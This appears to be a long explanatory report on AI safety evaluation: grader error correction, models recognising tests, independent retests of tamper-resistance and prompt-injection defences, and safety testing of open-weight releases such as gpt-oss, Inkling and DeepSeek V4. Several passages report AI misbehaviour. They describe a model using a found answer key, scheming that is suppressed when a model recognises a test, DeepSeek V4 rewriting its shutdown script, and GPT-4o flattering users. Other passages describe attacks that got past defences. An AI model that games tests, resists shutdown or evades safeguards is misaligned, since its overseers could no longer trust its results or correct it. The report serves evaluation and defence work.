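Suppose the grader flagged 30 of Heron's 500 answers as harmful, or 6%. People check a sample and find that the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. The corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or 2.3%, which is about 12 answers. If the grader instead caught only 60% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged no harmless ones, the same 30 flags would give a corrected rate of 10%, or 50 answers.

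A grader can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the grader judges about 80% of each model's answers correctly, but it reports success rates of 60% for the first model and 46% for the second. These figures imply that it catches 90% of harmful answers from the first model and 76% from the second, and wrongly flags 30% and 16% of the harmless ones. Correcting for the grader's error rates on each model brings both success rates back to 50%.

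A developer needs to check the grader separately on each model's answers, because the grader's error rate can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

The correction works badly when failures are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about ten of every eleven flags are false alarms. A small error in the estimated false positive rate would then be much larger than the actual rate of harmful answers. It's easier to have people read every flagged answer, as Moshood and colleagues did when they confirmed only 19 of 312.

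Reading the answers a grader flagged doesn't reveal the harmful answers it missed, though. Suppose the grader flags nothing in 300 tests but would catch only 80% of harmful answers. The highest plausible failure rate is then 0.99% divided by 0.8, or about 1.2%.

The formula can also give a corrected rate below zero, which is impossible. This would happen if Heron's observed rate were 2% and the false positive rate 4%. It would mean that either chance produced unusually few flags or the developer had measured the grader's mistakes on answers unlike Heron's. Even when the corrected rate is plausible, it is less certain than the observed rate. When the true and false positive rates differ by 0.6, as in the example of the two models, a margin of error of two percentage points becomes 3.3, not counting uncertainty in the error rates themselves.

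The correction also assumes that people agree on what a harmful answer is. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the cases their scorers disagreed on most. Many were borderline, such as a refusal followed by an explanation of the topic, or a general account of how data breaches expose private information. Some scorers penalise any substantive explanation, while others penalise only answers with usable detail. The developer has to choose a definition and publish it, because whether those answers are failures can't be settled by a formula.

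### When models recognise a test

Even an accurate score on a large, varied test describes only how a model behaves when someone tests it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer Anthropic's latest, so current models are probably better at telling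 tests from real use.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how often models notice a test unprompted, which is different from being able to spot one when asked. When Anthropic examined its models' internal activity, it found signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7, the model mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts. The internal and written figures come from different tests, but they suggest that developers who only read what a model writes will miss many cases.

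A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety claims only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In one clear case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and less when they added such reasoning.

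Other studies found weaker effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who edited the reasoning of open-weight models to add or remove statements about being tested and found at most a small effect on the answers. The paper also cites earlier work in which the size and direction of the effect varied from model to model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless developers specify which kind of awareness they measured. A good score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model behaved well because it recognized the test, but a developer can't assume that the effect is small for its own model without checking.

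Vishwarupe and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how much a model's ability to recognise a test could distort the result. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. If recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%. Running the test 30,000 times would measure the test rate very precisely but would not reveal that the real rate is higher.

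Mixing realistic scenarios into the test doesn't solve this if the developer reports only the average. A model that always behaves well in obvious tests and never in realistic ones would average 50% on an equal mix, and so would a model that behaves well half the time in both. The developer has to report a separate score for each setting.

Dangerous instructions that Heron gave during a test show what it can do, whether or not it recognised the test. But if it did recognise the test, a claim that its failure rate is below some limit could be wrong altogether. The test could also overstate the failure rate. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

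The most direct check is to give the model the same tasks in a test-like setting and a realistic one, and compare the results. But some tasks, such as scenarios that testers invent to provoke misbehaviour, have no realistic counterpart. In those cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues would classify the claim about real use as undetermined, however good the score.

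## Research defences tested again by others

Researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attacks they test it against. In several well-known cases, other researchers have repeated those tests or run harder ones and found that the defence performed much worse. One such defence is TAR, a safeguard for open-weight models. The team that developed it looked into the criticism, found two mistakes in its own work and narrowed its claim.

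### The first TAR claim

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tried to build a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. They wrote in the first version of their abstract that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

TAR first scrambles a model's internal activity on a dangerous topic. It then simulates short, 64-step fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the model still lacks the knowledge afterwards. The researchers hoped this resistance would carry over to much longer attacks.

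TAR's developers tested it on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with the same kind of proxy questions about biology that the Deep Ignorance team later used. The unprotected model scored 70.5%, and guessing would give 25%. After up to 28 fine-tuning attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps, the TAR model averaged 31.3%, while models with four other safeguards averaged between 57% and 60%. TAR also lowered the model's score on general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.9%.

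### Five runs of the same attack

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the original attacks on a TAR model released by the original team, using that team's code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random order of the training data. The original team had reported scores near guessing for two of the attacks and about 45% for the third. In the retest, the highest of the five scores for each attack was above 60%.

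The original scores were within the range of the five runs, so the first team had reported a real result. But a safeguard that fails in one run out of five gives little protection if runs are easy to repeat.

Qi and colleagues also found that an earlier TAR model could answer more questions correctly than its test score suggested. In the standard test, software checks which of four answer letters the model rates highest, and the model scored close to chance. When they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

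They then tested whether TAR removes knowledge, as the term "unlearning" implies, or only hides it. If the knowledge were gone, further training on text that doesn't contain it shouldn't bring it back. The score largely recovered after such training, so the model must have kept much of the knowledge.

Averaging the results of 28 attacks was another problem. Twenty of the attacks were variations on one approach with the same data, and only two used a less compute-intensive type of fine-tuning that both teams found could defeat TAR. If those two had brought the model back to 70% and the other 26 had left it at 25%, the average would be 28%. That looks like almost complete protection, although anyone who chose the less compute-intensive method would get past the safeguard.

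Qi and colleagues found similar problems with RepNoise, a defence meant to keep a model refusing harmful questions after fine-tuning. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions. In the retest, the worst of five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three training settings. They also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. This makes the original figure hard to interpret, because the overlap could have helped either the defence or the attack.

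They recommended that developers report the worst of several runs and state exactly which changes to a model a defence is supposed to withstand. They compared this to burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers find that useful even though a burglar with better tools or more time might get in.

### The TAR team's reply

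Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the main problems and explained them in an appendix to their revised paper. The weakness in chat format came from a dataset meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, which contained a lot of the material the model was meant to forget. The team cleaned the data and trained new models. Qi and colleagues checked a new model and confirmed that this weakness was gone, but found that the model had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

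The other mistake came from a widely used software library that overrode the researchers' random seeds. As a result, the test attacks presented the data only in orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing this, Tamirisa and colleagues also saw results vary at 1,000 steps, but nearly all the attacks gave consistent results up to 500. They made 500 steps the default length in their tests and ran each attack three times.

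| Test of TAR | Attacks | Score on biology questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, first version | Up to 28, some as long as 5,000 steps | 31.3% on average |
| Qi and colleagues | Three of the original attacks, 1,000 steps, five runs each | Above 60% in the highest run of each |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, revised version | 26, usually 500 steps, three runs each | 35.2% on average |

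*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims protection for "hundreds of steps" instead of thousands in the abstract published in 2025. This fits the evidence much better, but the abstract still says that adversaries "cannot" remove the safeguard. The researchers acknowledge in the paper that protection varied under the type of fine-tuning that needs less compute and under some training settings that TAR had not been trained against.

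The revised paper also reports the average of the three runs, not the worst one, which matters because the outcome seems to depend on chance. In an MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang also found that the same attack on TAR could succeed from some starting conditions and fail from others.

### TamperBench

Different teams test their defences with different attacks and scores, so it's hard to tell which defence is best. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of these were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including TAR.

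For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some models complied with harmful requests but had lost almost all their ability, so they would have been of little use to an attacker.

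Every model reached a harm score of about 0.68 or higher under at least one attack. The unprotected Llama model reached 0.88, and TAR lowered this by 0.21. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 16% on MMLU-Pro, against 44% for the unprotected model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The researchers used only 140 questions, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. TAR's harm score may therefore be lower partly because the model is less capable, since vague or unconvincing answers get lower harm scores.

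TamperBench measures refusals, while TAR's main claim was about knowledge of biology, so TamperBench doesn't directly retest that claim. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported only a modest gain on refusals. In their tests, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR after tampering, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

A defence called Triplet did best overall. It lowered the average harm score across malicious attacks by 0.25 and kept the model's general ability at 44%, but it lowered the worst score by only 0.01. An attacker would probably have to try more methods and settings against Triplet, but could eventually get nearly the same result as without it. Samuel Simko, one of the TamperBench researchers, is also the lead author of the Triplet paper, so another team still needs to test this favourable result.

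Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues that found the same pattern across the field. Papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other teams support only several hundred. TAR's revised claim fits this pattern. TamperBench does not cover defences that keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so it does not test the 10,000-step result from *Deep Ignorance*.

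### The same pattern in earlier and wider retests

Researchers had faced the same problem earlier with image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly, and many papers have proposed ways to prevent this. At first, researchers mostly tested these defences against fixed attacks. By 2020, nearly all researchers used adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it.

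In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, 12 for images and one for speech, and got past all of them. They contacted every original team before submitting their paper, and all but one, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked. Almost all the original papers had included adaptive tests, but some teams had reused someone else's attack on an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the original teams but fitted them more closely to each defence. The strength of an adaptive test as evidence therefore depends on the effort and skill of the people who ran it.

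Language-model researchers then returned to using weaker tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved success rates of more than 90% against most of the defences.

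MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time. When other researchers tested the defence again, an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit breaking, which had failed quickly under fine-tuning in the Deep Ignorance study, also failed against adaptive prompts in every case. The researchers checked all the successes by hand to make sure that the automated grader hadn't counted failed attacks as successes.

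Attackers did better when they knew how a defence worked, but they didn't always need to know. An automated attack on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full details. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. A developer who runs only automated attacks could therefore miss failures that a group of human attackers would find.

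These success rates do not rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's own test and the tests differed.

### How retesters choose their targets

All 13 defences in the 2020 study and all 12 language-model defences failed, but this does not mean that every published defence would fail. In both studies, the researchers chose defences to cover a range of techniques. Tramèr and colleagues say they did not drop any defence after seeing its result, which rules out one kind of bias, but they still picked the 13 by judgement. Even if the 12 language-model defences had been a random sample, the calculation used for a clean safety test would allow up to 22% of all such defences to survive.

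The choice of which defences to retest could make published defences look better or worse than they are. Qi and colleagues chose TAR and RepNoise because both papers clearly defined the attacks they covered and what would count as failure. Vaguer claims are harder to refute, so retests may mostly target researchers who state their claims clearly. On the other hand, a team that tries to break a defence and fails has less reason to publish, so defences that survived retesting may be missing from the record.

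The retesters are also unusually skilled. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three main retests by Tramèr, Qi, Nasr and their colleagues, and Florian Tramèr and Milad Nasr each worked on two. Their results are good evidence of what an expert can do with time and computing power, but not of how often an ordinary user would succeed.

### Broken defences that still help

Nasr and colleagues tested whether defences could be broken, not how hard that would be, so a defence that fails their test might still stop careless or impatient attackers. They make this point about detectors, the filters that scan text for attacks. The most resistant detector in their study, PIGuard, let 71% of adaptive attacks through. A company could reasonably use it as one layer of protection, but should not tell customers that it prevents prompt injection.

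TAR probably makes attacks take more effort too. In the revised tests, models with the four alternative safeguards averaged 61% to 66% on the biology questions after an attack, compared with 35.2% for TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues also write that an attacker who can't recover the dangerous knowledge is often left with a model that has lost much of its general ability. They concede that people can eventually get around such safeguards, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. Delaying an attacker by a few days would therefore matter much less for an open-weight model than for one behind an API, whose developer could use the time to respond.

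No language-model defence fully withstood the strongest attacks in these studies. The best example of a defence that held up is adversarial training for image classifiers, in which developers train a classifier on altered images and keep searching for new alterations that fool it as it learns. Nasr and colleagues credit this method with meaningful protection against the kinds of attack used in training. The protection is limited to those kinds of attack, so a developer who claims it should name them. Tramèr and colleagues found that several newer defences made adversarial training less effective when their developers combined the two.

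## Testing open-weight models before and after release

A company that hosts its own model can test it with the filters and account rules that will apply to its customers. When a company publishes the weights, it can't test the exact setup people will use, because they decide which filters to run and can retrain the model. To support a safety claim about the weights, a developer has to test them without filters or account rules, and again after someone has tried to make the model more dangerous. OpenAI did both for gpt-oss in 2025, as did Thinking Machines Lab for Inkling in 2026. A review by the research organisation RAND suggests that few other developers do both.

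### What changes when people download the weights

Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, gives harmful answers to 30 of 500 harmful requests. On the developer's website, a filter blocks 27 of those answers, so users see three, or 0.6%. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filter and get all 30, or 6%. Someone who fine-tunes Heron to stop refusing might get 450, or 90%. The developer could truthfully publish the 0.6% figure, but it applies only to the website and wouldn't justify releasing the weights.

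ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports on a recent test in which DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813, a later version of V4, tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. A company that planned to run the weights on its own servers would need the 40% figure.

Filters are also the easiest protection to remove. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that users can trivially disable any safeguard outside the model, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable the safeguards inside them. The tampering defences that other teams retested mostly slow this fine-tuning down rather than prevent it.

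A developer can't take back weights it has released. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. As Casper and colleagues note, it had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A company can release a hosted model on moderate evidence and correct mistakes later, but the evidence for releasing weights has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, even if someone invents a better way to modify the model.

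People use modified versions of open-weight models as well as the originals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a safety test covers one particular model, and that no one is required to test the versions others make from it before they reach users. Customers can also fine-tune some closed models for harmful purposes through the developer's API, but the developer can detect this and cut off their access.

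*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Such a test gives only a lower limit on what a better-equipped attacker could do.

### How few developers test for this

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that the leading developers of open-weight models ran rigorous safety tests or examined what happened once someone removed the safeguards. It noted that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models.

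In May 2026, RAND published a wider review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They argue that developers mostly rely on testing practices designed for closed models, which miss the risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches and compare them with current practice for 37 open-weight model families released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

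The researchers wrote the standard themselves, and one of them, Stephen Casper, had already argued for tests of this kind. More than one family might have passed a looser standard. The finding that most families met none of the approaches is harder to attribute to strictness, because a developer had to meet only one to avoid that result. The count also weights widely used and obscure families equally.

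### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined person could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their method malicious fine-tuning. They trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested them for dangerous capabilities.

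OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, its closed model, and with other open-weight models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, the level of dangerous capability at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open models, OpenAI writes, gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities but does not substantially advance the frontier". The company says the results "contributed to" its decision to release the model.

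That wording is restrained, and the test fits the claim much better than a refusal rate would. The argument is that gpt-oss is below High because, even after malicious fine-tuning, it is weaker than o3, which is itself below High. This requires the researchers to have come close to the worst an attacker could do, and o3 to be below High by a margin that readers can judge.

A model weaker than o3 could still cause more harm if it runs unsupervised on someone's own computer while o3 runs behind OpenAI's filters. This doesn't affect OpenAI's conclusion, because High is a level of capability, but a reader who took the comparison with o3 as a ranking of overall risk would be misled.

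The comparison with other open models has the same weakness as Thinking Machines Lab's claim about Inkling, because each release can raise the baseline for the next.

### METR's review

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method. OpenAI sent METR and other outside reviewers an early draft with preliminary results from o4-mini. It then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of their recommendations.

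For the review, OpenAI asked only for suggestions about bringing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, and it had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. The review is therefore evidence about the quality of the experiments, not an endorsement of the release.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent.

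| METR's urgent request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check ProtocolQA, a biology test, for robustness | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and reran all the models |
| Fine-tune on biology data more like that test | Added data of this kind |
| Show how scores change with more computing power per answer | Showed this for one test |
| Describe the attacker's assumed skills, data and computing power | Defined them in the paper |
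| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Added results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for the High level | Did not publish them |

The request about refusals helps developers avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Suppose Heron answers 70 of 100 biology questions, gets 40 right and refuses the other 30. It scores 40% overall but 57% on the questions it attempted. An attacker who trained away the refusals could expect a score well above 40%, so a developer who treated 40% as the limit of Heron's knowledge would understate the risk.

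ProtocolQA was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 hadn't beaten the expert baseline, so the case that o3 was below High seemed to depend heavily on that test. OpenAI later added another test, on which o3 also fell short of the experts. That strengthens the case, but outsiders still don't know which baselines a model has to beat to count as High.

When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". METR asked again after the paper came out, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits it had set before seeing the results. It shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. This is the weakest part of the published case, because readers can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 but have to trust OpenAI that o3 was below High.

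The review didn't cover every realistic attacker, because OpenAI assumed one with limited resources. That assumption excluded METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. Leaving out such a rare and well-funded user might be reasonable for a closed model, but with open weights, one capable team can do the expensive retraining and give the result to everyone, including people who couldn't have done it themselves.

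METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which was about criteria. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The partly addressed recommendation may explain the difference.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI did ask it to remove a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft. The passage was in the discussion of the criteria for High, the least transparent part of the study. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote, but readers don't know what the passage said about the differences.

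### What Inkling's tests cover

Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab tested for a much wider range of harms than OpenAI's study, which covered only biology and cybersecurity. For weapons and hacking, the lab tested both the model's knowledge and its ability to apply it in realistic settings. It also tested direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the model as an agent. Another set of tests used text, images and audio in 17 languages and paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, which can reveal excessive refusals.

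Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

Most people who download Inkling will probably run it without trying to make it less safe, so Handshake AI's tests are useful evidence about how it might treat a vulnerable user. They are much weaker evidence about what could happen if someone retrains the model to get harmful output. The company's fine-tuning study is the relevant evidence for that case.

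The company says both Inkling models were "in line with other open-weight models" on its internal tests, without naming those models or saying how close the scores were. OpenAI's comparison was easier to assess because it named o3 and a threshold, although OpenAI didn't disclose how it defined the threshold.

Thinking Machines Lab also proposes releasing models in stages. A developer could begin with a monitored API, then offer fine-tuning on its own servers, and publish the weights only if the evidence from earlier stages supports it. The developer would learn from real use while it could still withdraw the model. This seems sensible, but API users can't modify the weights freely, so some problems that depend on doing so would appear only after the weights are published.

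### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a new risk policy. The policy treats downloadable weights and hosted services as separate releases, each with its own assessment. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must test candidates for open release with no service-level safeguards in place. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

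In each of these areas, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
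| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis finds a safety margin below the red lines, and DeepSeek records it internally |

The separate tiers are a good idea, because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be among the best at hacking. The policy also handles a gradually rising baseline better than Inkling's claim does, because a model even slightly more capable than the strongest open model in a risk area would be in L2 and need further analysis.

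*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the policy also requires staff to record both the risk a release adds on its own and how much it adds to the total risk over time. But an L1 rating doesn't mean a model is safe, because it only compares the model with another open model.

Testing without service safeguards shows what people can do with the weights as downloaded. This corresponds to Heron's 6%. To learn about the 90%, a developer would need to fine-tune the model, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab did. For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prefer safeguards that keep working after release, which at least rules out relying on website filters.

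The top tier, L3, has the strictest rule, but outsiders can see the least evidence for it. DeepSeek can publish an L3 model's weights if its own analysis finds enough margin between the remaining risk and the red line. But according to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis. Outsiders therefore couldn't verify a claim that an L3 model had enough margin. They have much the same problem with OpenAI's thresholds for High, which are unpublished.

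The ethics committee has at least seven members, and 程 reports that they come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Some of them will therefore judge releases that their own teams want, but DeepSeek promises to keep the people who run safety tests separate from those who manage releases.

DeepSeek's policy should at least change what the company publishes. In future model cards, it has to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including those from outside testers) and give reasons for the release. V4's card had no safety results. So far, though, DeepSeek has only made commitments about future models, whereas OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab described tests they had already run.

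### Outside tests of DeepSeek V4

Open weights make some outside checks easier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends. CAISI (2026) published the results on May 1, a week after the model's release. It used nine benchmarks that it had committed to in advance, and it tested capability but not safeguards.

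On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table omits three of the nine benchmarks, all mathematics contests, on which V4 scored 96% or 97% and slightly beat Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
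|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (scientific reasoning) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's report leaves out the last three benchmarks, on which V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by an average of about 16 points. On the other six, including the mathematics contests, V4 led by less than one point on average. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the tasks, so that score is less certain.

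CAISI also put all the results on one scale, where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

This doesn't show that DeepSeek's scores were false, and CAISI reproduced the company's result on GPQA-Diamond. Test questions may have leaked into V4's training data, which would inflate its scores on public benchmarks, or V4 may be weaker at the kinds of tasks that DeepSeek left out. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months, a larger gap than its benchmark results implied and closer to CAISI's estimate of eight months.

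CAISI has its own perspective because it is part of a government that wants to know how far China is behind. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly after seeing the results, but it still chose which benchmarks to include.

The choice of benchmarks will matter more under DeepSeek's new policy, because a model's tier depends on how it compares with others. If DeepSeek had judged V4's hacking ability by its 32% score on CAISI's test, it would have placed V4 well below the leading closed models. A different test might have shown a much smaller gap and pushed V4 towards L3. Developers want high scores when they advertise a model and have reason to prefer low ones when they assess its risks. One safeguard would be to publish the choice of benchmarks for each risk area before testing the model.

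Researchers at FAR.AI found that V4 refused every direct harmful request, but that its safeguards failed almost completely under adversarial testing (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). A model card that reported only the refusals could have shown a perfect score. If V4 was one of the models Inkling was compared with, a result "in line with other open-weight models" might mean little.

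DeepSeek later paid for an outside assessment itself. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the source of the shutdown figures, states that Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Those are better terms than METR had, although a paid assessor may still hope for more work from DeepSeek. Concordia did publish unwelcome results. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Concordia found the model had improved but that people could still bypass its safeguards.

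All three groups published their findings when people could already download the tested models. DeepSeek can use the findings to improve its next version, but the weights from April will still be in circulation. Outsiders also can't keep up with all the modified copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* explains that testing thousands of models would be hard, especially with tampering attacks, which each take a lot of computing power.

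## Outside reviews of the large labs' safety reports

The large labs publish long reports on their tests, so outsiders can check whether the results support the conclusions. Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, did this using only published reports. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seldom explained how their results showed that their models lacked dangerous abilities, even though the models often appeared to do well on the tests.

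### OpenAI's biology tests of o3

OpenAI classes a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In 2025 it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of this, but that o3 was still below that threshold. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting as evidence.

On the first test, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning it can barely separate good models from better ones. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts.

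Taken at face value, these results suggest that o3 was dangerous. To conclude that it was below High, OpenAI needed another premise, such as that a novice with expert written advice would still fail in the laboratory. That may well be true, but according to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI neither explained how it reached its conclusion nor said what results would change its mind. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI would have concluded anything different if o3 had scored higher on every test.

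The other labs' reports had similar gaps. DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, a model it thought might be dangerous, but a less capable model can be dangerous too. DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to fit its claim, although it didn't give the threshold.

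One reader of the post defended the labs' high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a model to remember things over a long project or learn as it goes, so a high score may be weak evidence of real usefulness. This might have supplied the premise missing from OpenAI's argument. But the reader couldn't see why, on this view, Anthropic would treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe.

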